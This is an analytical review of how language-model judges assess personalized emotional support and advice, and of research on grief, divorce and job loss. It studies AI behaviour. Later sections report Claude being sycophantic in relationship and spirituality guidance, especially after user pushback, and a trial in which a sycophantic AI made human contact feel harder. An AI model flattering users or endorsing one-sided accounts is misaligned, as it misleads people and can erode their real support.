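Researchers can also keep a reply the same and vary what the judge knows about the person who received it. A context-blind judge sees only the conversation, while a context-aware judge also sees information about the person, such as a profile or a record of earlier conversations. If their scores differ, the context-blind judge may have missed something, or the extra information may have biased the context-aware judge. Three studies have made this comparison, all with language models as judges, and it is often hard to tell which explanation is right.

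### A simulated user with private thoughts

*EmoHarbor*, the source of the earlier example about a failed presentation, is a test in which a language model judges support from the point of view of a particular user. Each simulated user has a profile with four parts:

- demographic facts, such as age and occupation
- preferences, including personality, habits and way of speaking
- the problem, with the user's emotional state and goals
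- a script for how this user would react to different kinds of reply

Ye and colleagues based 100 Chinese profiles on questionnaires from real people and used a language model to expand them. For a separate English test, they added problems and scripts to 100 profiles from an existing collection.

The simulation then splits the user into three roles:

1. **The thinker** reads the supporter's latest reply and writes the user's private reaction, including what the user makes of it, how they feel and what they now want.
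2. **The talker** turns that reaction into the user's next message, or ends the conversation.
3. **The evaluator** reads the whole conversation, including the private reactions, and scores it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities.

GPT-4o plays the thinker and the talker, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B plays the evaluator. The supporter never sees the private reactions.

Suppose the user is Ruth, the widow from the earlier example who feels as much relief as sadness. The supporter writes, "You must miss him every minute." The thinker might write, "Not every minute. I slept last night. What does that make me?" The talker types, "Yes, it's been hard." A judge who sees only the messages would probably conclude that the reply helped, but the evaluator can see that it made Ruth feel worse.

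### Agreement with real users

To check the method, Ye and colleagues had 50 people discuss a real problem of their own with up to five chatbots, without knowing which was which. The participants rated each conversation on the same ten qualities. Four language models then scored the 183 usable conversations with different amounts of information.

The quality closest to fit is appropriateness, which covers how well the replies match the user's context, needs and history. The table shows how strongly each model's appropriateness scores correlated with the users' own.

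| Judge | Conversation only | With profile | With profile and simulated reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

All four judges came closer to the users' ratings when they had both the profile and the simulated reactions. The extra information made much less difference on safety, which covers offensive, misleading or harmful replies. Qwen3-235B's correlation rose only from 0.43 to 0.46, and Kimi-K2's fell from 0.54 to 0.46. This makes sense because an outside reader can recognize an insult without knowing much about its target.

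Even the best agreement on appropriateness is modest. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, then with a correlation of 0.44 the judge would rank two conversations in the same order as the users' ratings about 65 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.28 it would do so about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because some people rate everything generously and a profile is unlikely to reveal that.

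For every judge, the simulated reactions raised the correlation more than the profile did. This is a little odd, because a language model invented the reactions from the profile and the conversation, so they contained no new facts about the person. They may have helped partly by making the judge consider the conversation one turn at a time. Researchers could test this by giving the judge reactions based on somebody else's profile and seeing how much of the improvement remained.

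### Do models "consistently fail" to tailor?

Ye and colleagues tested 20 models and concluded that they are good at generic empathy but "consistently fail to tailor support to individual user contexts". Their own scores don't support such a strong claim. Two of the ten qualities concern personalization. One is appropriateness, and the other is whether the supporter adapts its strategy to the user. On the scale for appropriateness, a 3 means that the supporter occasionally uses information about the user, and a 4 means that it relates its replies effectively to the user's background. These are some of the results from the Chinese test:

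| Model | Appropriateness | Adapting strategy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5 | 3.80 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.76 | 3.83 | 4.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.61 | 3.67 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.70 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.57 |

The best models do fairly well on both personalization items, scoring close to 4. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 score higher for appropriateness than for empathy. The claim fits GPT-4o better, since its empathy score is well above its other two scores. SoulChat2.0, a small model trained on empathetic conversations, received almost the lowest possible score for appropriateness.

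Newer models did even better in the English test. GPT-5.2 scored 4.65 for appropriateness and 4.39 for adapting its strategy, while GPT-5 scored 4.12 and 3.81 with the same users. GPT-5.2 scored lower, 3.68, for improving the user's mood.

The scores should be read with some caution because Qwen3-235B was the evaluator and also had the highest average in the Chinese test, at 4.13 against 4.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues suggest that its training in Chinese explains its strength, but it may also favor replies like its own. The check against real users can't show whether it does, because none of the 50 people talked to Qwen3-235B. Scoring the same conversations with one of the other three judges would be a simple way to test this.

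The instructions may also have lowered some scores. The supporters had to average 28 words per reply and could not exceed 97, which leaves little room for specific advice. The thinker's instructions included sample reactions to imitate. Some were positive, such as feeling understood, but one was "Too generic," so the simulated user might complain about generic replies more readily than a real user would.

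It is also unclear whether the supporter models were given the user's profile. *EmoHarbor* formally describes the supporter as seeing only the conversation, but its published instructions for supporters end with a slot for the user's personal information. A low score means that the models failed to use the profile if they had it, but may mean that they failed to ask about the user if they didn't, which would call for a different remedy.

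Ye and colleagues also found that the variance in scores between models was 0.745 times the variance among simulated users of the same model. They interpret this as showing that models differed substantially more than users did, but a ratio below 1 means that they differed less. About 43 percent of the variation came from which model gave the support, and about 57 percent from differences among users. Some of that 57 percent will be noise or users who rate every model generously, but much of the rest could come from one chatbot suiting some people much better than others.

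### Advice that is safe for some people

Knowledge of the person can matter even more when a reply recommends doing something. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put 48 questions about health and personal finance, none containing personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the eight themes was mental health and stress, with questions such as "What's the best way to deal with feeling isolated and anxious?"

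People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and few friends. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for particular clients.

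For a generic user, the answers averaged between 4.6 and 5.1, or about "safe", depending on the model and the subject. The same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients, and between 5.1 and 5.8 for clients with low vulnerability. A score given without knowledge of the person therefore seems to fit someone of moderate vulnerability, and can be too strict or too lenient for others.

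One profile describes Aisha, a 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently returned to a healthy weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommends that she eat a little less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for an adult who wants to lose weight, but it could trigger a relapse in Aisha.

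The answer advises people with a history of disordered eating to check with a healthcare professional, but only at the end, after detailed instructions for cutting calories. A chatbot could have asked about eating disorders first and given the instructions only if the person said no.

### Adding facts to the question

Real users often include some information about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings. For each theme, ten professionals ranked 14 kinds of fact by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked the same kinds by how likely they would be to mention them.

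With five facts, scores for the answers to highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than with a context-blind judge. Kempermann and colleagues understate the effect of the added facts when they call it minimal. In finance, five facts reduced the gap for highly vulnerable clients by 49 to 62 percent, depending on the model. In health, they reduced it by 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 38 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

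The researchers' choice of ranking made no significant difference. For health questions, the five facts that users said they would mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals wanted. But what people say they would mention may differ from what they type when they are upset. The experiment also didn't let the models ask for missing information.

The professionals agreed much less about some themes than others. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.84 for debt, 0.38 for mental health and stress, and 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. These figures are rough because only ten people ranked the facts for each theme. But a standard list of intake questions may work better for debt than for distress, where a chatbot probably needs to base its next question on what the person has just told it.

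### Real users and their earlier conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied Kempermann and colleagues' scoring method to real conversations. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their chat histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies twice, first without any information from earlier conversations and then with a profile of lasting facts the user had revealed before, such as an illness, a family conflict or money trouble.

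The second scoring was possible for only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, because the others had no relevant history. Among these, knowledge of the user's history raised the share rated high-risk (3 or lower) from 29.3 to 44.9 percent. The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country.

Conversations about emotional wellbeing had the second-largest increase, at 14 to 24 points, behind fitness at 26 to 30 points. In India, the high-risk share for emotional wellbeing rose from 40.7 to 61.7 percent, the highest of any topic there. After the researchers accounted for the first score and for the user's country, age and gender, emotional wellbeing conversations had the highest odds of becoming high-risk, at 3.5 times those for general health information.

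In one case, a user in Brazil wanted to build a relationship with a relative, and ChatGPT encouraged openness and closeness. The judge first gave this reply a 7, then a 1 after learning from the user's profile that the relative had abused the user in childhood. Most people would probably agree that this fact changes what a good reply should contain.

The other case is more debatable. A user in Pakistan asked how to respond to messages from a former partner, and ChatGPT responded sympathetically and suggested professional help. The score fell from 6 to 1 because the user's profile recorded severe suicidal thoughts and a habit of self-punishing rumination, which speculation about the former partner could make worse. The concern is reasonable, but the lowest possible score seems harsh for a reply that recommended professional help.

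These scores don't show that ChatGPT failed to use the information it had, because the conversations date from December 2022 to February 2026, and for part of that time it couldn't draw on earlier chats. The users with a history also had riskier conversations. In India, for example, 29.3 percent of their conversations were high-risk even without the profile, compared with 21.5 percent of all health conversations. So the increases may not apply to people who use ChatGPT only occasionally.

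### Does a profile just make the judge harsher?

A judge that reads about a user's illness, debt and isolation may become more cautious about everything, including advice that those facts don't affect. The instructions in both safety studies encouraged this by allowing the judge to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability.

In Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment, the scores for highly vulnerable clients fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points. This rule could account for about half of that drop, and for nearly all of the one-point gap that remained in the second experiment after the researchers added five facts to the question. That experiment is therefore weak evidence that five facts are too few to make an answer safe.

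Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered this problem. Before giving an overall score, their judge separately scored how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the reply's safeguards were. The one-point rule didn't apply to these scores, but all three still moved toward greater risk when the judge had the profile. On average, the likelihood score rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points, the severity score rose by 0.32 to 0.39, and the safeguards score fell by 0.39 to 0.49. Changes in these three scores explained 87.5 percent of the variation in how much the overall score changed.

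So the rule probably didn't produce the whole effect. But the judge gave these scores after searching the user's age, gender, health, family, money and location for added risks, and a judge that had become more cautious in general would also move all three. More reassuringly, the profile raised the score in 11.5 to 14.3 percent of conversations, for example because it showed that the user wasn't exposed to a danger the judge had assumed.

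A better control would be to have the judge score the advice to the Brazilian user with the history of someone equally vulnerable who had a loving family. If the score still fell to 1, the judge was reacting to vulnerability in general. Researchers could also repeat the context-blind scoring to see how many conversations change category by chance. Neither safety study reports either check.

No clinician checked the context-aware scores. One of the researchers read 128 conversations that the context-blind judge had rated high-risk and found a specific fault in each. This supports those ratings but not the ones that depended on the user's history. Neither study measured what happened to the users, some of whom may have ignored the advice or followed it without harm.

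Health and finance advice is also an imperfect proxy for emotional support. Few comforting remarks are as dangerous as a calorie target can be for someone with anorexia. But a reply can be safe and still miss what is troubling someone, and a safety score wouldn't show that. The Brazilian case falls in between, since the conversation was about a relationship but the advice could have led the user back to an abuser.

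### How closely simulated users resemble people

*EmoHarbor* does measure emotional support, but most of its results depend on simulated users. Ye and colleagues found that human judges preferred conversations with their full simulation to conversations with simpler profiles 64 percent of the time. In a similar check for *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), three graduate students in clinical psychology chose between users from different simulators. These comparisons can show which simulator is more lifelike, but the best one may still imitate people poorly.

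Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same customer service tasks. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were mostly too polite and cooperative. GPT-4o, which plays the user in *EmoHarbor*, was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. Only 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent for people. The service chatbot succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. A simulated Ruth might likewise describe her relief clearly in her second message, even if the real Ruth would take an hour to mention it or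 never mention it at all.

*EmoHarbor* tries to prevent this by letting its users object, lose patience or leave. That may help, but when Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions to correct the faults they had found, the simulator's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some behaviors became more human. They caution that their results may not extend to clinical or social conversations.

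Simulations may be least accurate for people unlike the typical user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a shopping assistant succeeded with simulated and real customers. The results differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant's success rate also ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model simulated the customer.

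*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison to emotional support. In the study, 530 people in 52 countries talked to four models about several subjects, including their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real ones. But they reproduced individuals' choices poorly, far below the consistency of people's own judgments, and they were much more alike than the real participants.

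*EmoHarbor* may have the same strengths and weaknesses. Ye and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, generally gave better support than other models. That broad finding is probably more reliable than the test's assessment of whether a reply suited a particular user, though that assessment matters most in a test of fit.

### Informed judges are still outsiders

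Two other studies report much higher agreement between people and language models that judge replies using personal information. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and chose the more personalized and useful of two replies. They made 419 choices, and a language model given the same profile agreed with the majority in 90 percent of cases. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model and human raters applied the same personal criteria to 2,830 pairs of replies and agreed on 97.5 percent of them.

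Both figures are far above the roughly 65 percent implied by the best correlation for appropriateness in *EmoHarbor*, partly because some of the choices were easy. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the human raters gave the better replies an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. A more important difference is that the human raters in these two studies worked from a description of someone else, while the people in *EmoHarbor* rated support for their own problems.

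These results suggest that language models can apply a written profile about as well as an outside reader can, but they don't show that the profile contains what matters to the person. If Ruth's profile described her only as a recent widow who lived alone, a student and a model might both choose a reply about loneliness, and nothing in the profile would indicate that she was ashamed of feeling relieved.

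## Confident general advice during life transitions

A supporter who knows only that Ruth is a recent widow has to rely on beliefs about widows in general. That may do little harm after a bad day at work, but it is riskier in a life transition, because a death, divorce or lost job can change a person's income, home, routine and relationships at once, and people's circumstances already differ widely. People in transition may also face decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling a house. Most people go through such changes only a few times, so they have little experience to help them judge confident advice.

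### The five stages of grief

The best-known general account of a life transition comes from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross. In *On Death and Dying* (1969), she described five stages in dying people: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based the stages on interviews with terminally ill patients, but she also applied them to the patients' families, and many people came to see them as the normal course of grief.

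Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017), in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*, argue that everyone, including bereaved people, should discard the stage model of grief. They object that it lacks sound evidence, is conceptually unclear, doesn't explain grief, and doesn't help services recognize who is at risk or decide whom to treat. They are most disturbed that expecting stages can harm people who don't go through them. A widower who never feels angry may wonder whether he really loved his wife, and his family may tell him he is in denial.

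Stroebe and Schut developed a rival account, in which bereaved people move back and forth between facing the loss and getting on with life, so they are not neutral. But Kübler-Ross came to agree with part of the criticism. In a 2005 book with David Kessler, she wrote that not everyone goes through all the stages or follows a set order.

Maciejewski and colleagues (2007) tested the sequence with 233 bereaved people. Average levels of disbelief, yearning, anger and depression peaked in roughly the order that a stage theory predicts. However, acceptance was the most common response from the start, and yearning, which isn't one of Kübler-Ross's stages, was the most common painful one. Even if the averages had matched the predicted order perfectly, that wouldn't show that individuals follow it. If some people are mainly angry in spring and others mainly depressed in autumn, average anger will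 peak before average depression, even though nobody has moved from anger to depression.

The five-stage model of grief remains popular. *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (Avis, Stroebe and Schut, 2021) cites a survey in which 30 percent of the public said that grief definitely progresses through predictable stages, and another 38 percent said it probably does. Among mental health professionals, the figures were 8 and 38 percent. In an Italian survey of teachers, the public and health and social care workers outside mental health, 94.8 percent endorsed the idea (*Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People’s Needs*). Avis and colleagues also examined 72 websites about grief and found the five stages on 44 of them. More than half of those 44 included a warning that the stages need not come in order, but the sites often endorsed the model without criticizing it.

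Language models learn from text like this, so they could easily pass the idea on. None of these studies tested chatbots, and a current model may well explain the criticisms if asked about the five stages. The idea is harder to notice when a reply doesn't name it, as when a chatbot assures someone who feels calm that anger will come later.

### Different paths after the death of a spouse

To see how individuals change, researchers need to follow the same people over time, ideally from before the loss. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) used data on 205 people from an average of about two and a half years before their spouse died, and from 6 and 18 months afterward. The researchers sorted people by how their depression changed, and five patterns covered 90 percent of the sample.

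The table shows each group's average depression score, with higher scores meaning more depression. The last row is the average across the five groups, weighted by group size.

| Pattern | Share of sample | Before the death | 6 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | 46% | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.54 |
| Chronic grief | 16% | −0.53 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Common grief | 11% | −0.45 | 0.76 | −0.41 |
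| Depressed, then improved | 10% | 2.02 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Chronic depression | 8% | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five groups | | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The average rises after the death and then returns almost to where it began. Only the common grief group, 11 percent of the sample, followed that path, although it matches the popular picture of grief that fades with time.

The resilient group reported some symptoms of grief but didn't become depressed. Bereavement specialists have often distrusted this reaction. In a 1993 survey that Bonanno and colleagues cite, 65 percent of researchers and clinicians believed that absent grief usually comes from denial or inhibition, and 76 percent believed in delayed grief. Only 3.9 percent of the 205 people showed a delayed reaction. People in the resilient group had marriages about as good as those in the grieving groups, and interviewers found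 them just as warm. It would probably be wrong to tell such a person that they haven't let themselves grieve yet.

The people who improved had the least positive and most mixed feelings about their marriages beforehand, so the death may have ended a long period of strain for some of them. By 18 months, chronic grief and chronic depression looked much alike, but the grief had begun after the first interview and the depression before it. A supporter could learn a lot by asking how the person had been before the death.

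Personality was less helpful for telling people apart. The chronic grief group had been more dependent on other people than the resilient group, but the gap was only about half a standard deviation. A chatbot that predicted chronic grief from a dependent personality would often be wrong.

People who write to a chatbot may also differ from bereaved people in general. "Most people recover" is a fair summary for widowed people as a whole. But of the about 70 people in the five main groups whose pattern included raised depression at six months, only the 22 in the common grief group had recovered a year later. "Give it time" is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds for someone who is still depressed after half a year. *Disturbed grief*, a summary for clinicians, reports that about 10 percent of bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder and that psychological treatment can be effective.

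How many people follow each path depends on the loss and the method. *Trajectories of prolonged grief one to six years after a natural disaster* (Sveen, Bergh Johannesson and colleagues, 2018) studied bereaved Swedish tourists who had survived the 2004 tsunami. It classed 41 percent as resilient, 48 percent as recovering and 11 percent as having chronic grief. Losing a child was the strongest predictor of chronic grief. *Psychosocial resilience surrounding age-typical losses among older adults in Sweden* followed life satisfaction over 25 years and found that only about 30 percent bounced back or recovered, though some of the decline may reflect old age rather than the loss. Neither study found a single path that fits everyone.

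### Divorce and job loss

A long-running German survey that interviews the same people every year shows similar variation after other transitions. Among 817 participants who divorced, average life satisfaction fell as the divorce approached and partly recovered afterward (Lucas, 2005). Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) looked for separate paths in the same survey and found that about seven in ten people who divorced stayed fairly stable, about one in five declined and about one in ten improved.

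Lucas and colleagues (2004) found that average life satisfaction dropped sharply when people lost their jobs and didn't fully recover even after they found work again. But when Galatzer-Levy, Bonanno and Mancini (2010) grouped 774 people who had lost jobs by how their satisfaction changed over time, they found that most had stayed fairly stable. The average fell mainly because some people had suffered badly.

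The size of the stable group is disputed. Infurna and Luthar (2016) reanalyzed the survey data on the death of a spouse, divorce and unemployment. When their model allowed more variation in how people within a group changed, far fewer people counted as resilient. This weakens the claim that most people come through unharmed and further supports the view that people differ.

Surveys of life satisfaction also don't show what anyone should do, because they don't measure how well people handle practical decisions. Someone who stays satisfied after losing a job may still miss a deadline for benefits.

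In simulations of people following AI financial advice, most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, whereas around 40 percent of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 saved, according to Stanford GSB. General advice could clearly help many of them. However, Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the advice often fails to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment. Someone whose income has just stopped can't save more each month, even though that is sensible advice for most people.

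### The same advice in five households

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "My husband and I have split up. Should I stay in the house or go?" A common answer is to make no major decisions for a year. Some friends might tell her to leave and make a fresh start. The table shows how each piece of advice could affect her in different circumstances.

| Her circumstances | If she waits a year | If she leaves now |
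|---|---|---|
| She feels safe, and her husband still pays his share | She gets time to think | She may give up a home she would have kept |
| Her savings cover two months of the mortgage | She may fall into arrears | She can cut her costs if she has somewhere cheaper to go |
| Her husband has threatened her | She remains within his reach | She may escape, but needs a safety plan because violence can increase around a separation |
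| Her parents abroad have offered her and the children a home | The children can stay at their school while the parents agree on arrangements | She may break the law if she takes the children without their father's consent |
| Her visa depends on the marriage | She may lose her right to stay | She still has the visa problem |

The advice to "keep busy" has the same weakness. A new evening class may help the woman who feels safe and has money, but the one with the visa problem needs those hours to find a lawyer.

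Advice that suits most people can also do more harm than good overall. Suppose 100 women send this message, and waiting helps 90 of them by 1 point each but harms the other ten by 15 points each. The total is 90 − 150 = −60. If the chatbot asked about safety, money and immigration first and didn't tell those ten to wait, the total would be 90. Some people want an answer and will give up if they are asked questions first, but if 20 of the 90 did so and lost the benefit, the total would still be 70. With these invented numbers, asking is better whenever waiting would harm the ten by more than 2 points each. Asking would not be worthwhile if the worst result were minor, such as a boring evening class.

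### What people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how often people bring such decisions to a chatbot. The company, which develops Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier found that in 37,657 of these, or about 6 percent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 27 percent were about health and wellness, 26 percent about careers, 12 percent about relationships and 11 percent about personal finance.

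The study didn't count life transitions separately, but its examples include people deciding whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. Some people asked about immigration, credit card debt, medication doses or the care of infants. Some people said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. In 22 percent of the conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. People in many of the other conversations may also have had support but not mentioned it.

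Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of guidance conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic, so they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, roughly 1,100, or about a third of the total. In some of these, Claude agreed that another person was in the wrong based only on the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

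Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9 percent of those without pushback. Users pushed back in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in the other domains. They sometimes criticized Claude's first assessment or supplied what Anthropic calls a flood of one-sided detail.

Anthropic used these patterns to create training scenarios for its next models. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new scenarios. The company also used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assess its product. Staff checked only a small number of the results, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the transcripts what people did next.

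### What people do with the answers

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Participants in the advice groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot's instructions emphasized safety, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant. They contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

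By then, 75.6 percent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group. People followed it slightly more often when the chatbot had their personal information (77.7 percent) than when it didn't (73.6 percent). Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent followed the advice. People were not clearly less likely to follow advice that was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse.

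These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. People also don't accept everything a chatbot recommends. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it. But bad reasons are easier to notice than a chatbot's failure to ask about a visa.

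Following the advice didn't make people better off than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people in the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing, perhaps because they had just been thinking about a problem. At follow-up, the gap was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. The people who followed advice may have been more motivated to change in the first place.

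An average close to zero could hide that some people benefited and others got worse. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this with short measures of depression and anxiety. About 6 to 8 percent of people in each group worsened enough to cross a clinical threshold, with no clear difference between groups. This is some evidence against widespread harm, but a mood questionnaire two or three weeks later might not detect a bad decision about a house or a job.

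The trial also used a separate model to check every message and replace those it considered harmful, a safeguard that ordinary chatbots may lack. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09 percent of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Such a filter would be less likely to catch advice that is harmful only in one person's circumstances. Participants had one conversation each, mostly about fairly minor issues, so the results may not apply to someone who consults a chatbot every night during a divorce.

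### Three faults in one reply

Suppose a man writes, "My wife wants a divorce because she's having a midlife crisis. Should I move out for a while?" The chatbot replies, "It sounds like she's going through a midlife crisis. Move out for a few weeks to give her space, and she'll come back."

This reply treats a one-sided account as fact. The chatbot has never heard from the wife, who might say that she has been unhappy for ten years. The reply is also too confident, because nobody could know from one message whether she will come back. And the advice to move out may be wrong for him. If he looks after the children every afternoon, leaving could disrupt their lives and weaken his position in a dispute over where they live.

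Fixing one fault can leave the others. "You could consider moving out" is suitably tentative, but it is still bad advice for a father in his position. If the chatbot asks more about his life, his answers may reveal that he has children, but they will still give only his side of the marriage. The extra detail could even make his account more persuasive, as it apparently did in some of Anthropic's conversations. The chatbot needs to make clear whose view it is repeating, as in "You see this as a midlife crisis. Has she told you why she wants the divorce?"

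Overconfidence has a different remedy, which is to match the strength of a claim to how often claims like it prove right. If a chatbot tells 100 separated people that their partner will return and 20 partners do, it has misled the other 80, even if every reply was kind. It can still be confident about some things, such as that a separated person should get legal advice before signing anything.

An AI that accepts one-sided accounts may also affect the relationships that people rely on during a transition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters in 12 sessions over three weeks, including questionable plans such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic AI made dealing with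 other people seem harder and less rewarding. A newly separated person who starts to find friends tiresome could lose help that a chatbot can't give, such as a spare room.

### Should a chatbot give a verdict?

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that when a user asks a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the person think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said that new behavior for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon.

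This policy has advantages. The user knows far more about the relationship than the chatbot does, and will have to live with the decision. Declining to give a verdict also keeps the chatbot from siding with the user against someone it has never heard from. Since people tend to follow AI advice even when the stakes are high, hasty advice to leave could end relationships that might have recovered.

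But a list of pros and cons can be as general as a verdict. "You would have more independence, but you might feel lonely" applies to almost any break-up. If the user has mentioned that her boyfriend checks her phone and has hit her, a balanced list would also wrongly treat staying as an ordinary option. The chatbot should tell her that this is abuse, ask whether she is safe now, and help her reach people who can plan a safe exit with her. Therapists who criticized chatbots for being too directive also said they would be direct in a crisis themselves.

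Anthropic puts more weight on candor in its description of good guidance. It compares Claude to "a brilliant friend" who speaks frankly but admits limits and avoids confident verdicts based on one side of a story. Both companies want to preserve the user's freedom to decide, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Neither statement gives a precise rule for when a chatbot should recommend a course of action.

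Asking questions first can help a chatbot fit its advice to the person, but its questions can also change what people intend to do, even if it recommends nothing. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either by talking with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. Both groups covered the same topics in the same order. Those who talked to the agent ended the program less committed to their career plans, in both a student sample and a national one. That could be good for someone with a poor plan but bad for someone who only needed encouragement.

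Withholding advice can also fail people. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One reply tells the person to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends and family. A better one acknowledges the fear, then advises the person to apply for unemployment benefits today, work out how long the savings will last, check the options for continuing health insurance and start looking for work.

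Those steps are general enough to suit many Americans who have just lost a job. But they answer the question, and a delay could be costly for someone with two months of savings. The example supports the view that good general advice is sometimes enough, at least when the person has already given the most important facts.

Ariel and Laban measured this failure by testing 18 models on 230 scenarios they wrote. Raters imagined deleting the purely supportive sentences from each reply and judged whether enough useful content remained. In scenarios where a practical obstacle called for guidance, failure rates ranged from 0 to 37.7 percent across models. More capable models tended to do better, so making a chatbot warm does not inevitably cause this failure.

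The benchmark also found the opposite fault in some models, which gave unrequested solutions in up to 41.9 percent of cases where people needed only empathy. Some of these models almost never withheld practical help when it was needed. A chatbot can't avoid both faults by always advising or always holding back.

Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios and scored the replies themselves, but two outside raters who scored a sample largely agreed with them. A more important limit for judging fit is that each obstacle was stated in the message or could be inferred from it, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would discover a visa problem that the user hadn't thought to mention.

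The strongest reason for plain advice is that some people have nobody else to ask. Telling them to see a lawyer or a therapist may be correct and still leave them with nothing they can do tonight. Chatbots' general advice also compares well with what people find online. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice on wellbeing above the top-voted advice on Reddit, overall and for effectiveness. But the experts were judging replies to other people, so they could have missed advice that didn't suit the person who asked.

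How directly a chatbot should advise probably depends on whether the question is about facts or the person's values. If someone asks whether a benefit claim has a deadline, the chatbot should answer clearly if it knows the rules where the person lives. It has much less basis for a verdict on a question of values, such as whether to end a marriage that is unhappy but safe. Many questions involve both. Someone deciding whether to divorce may need a clear explanation of what happens to a pension before they can think about the rest.

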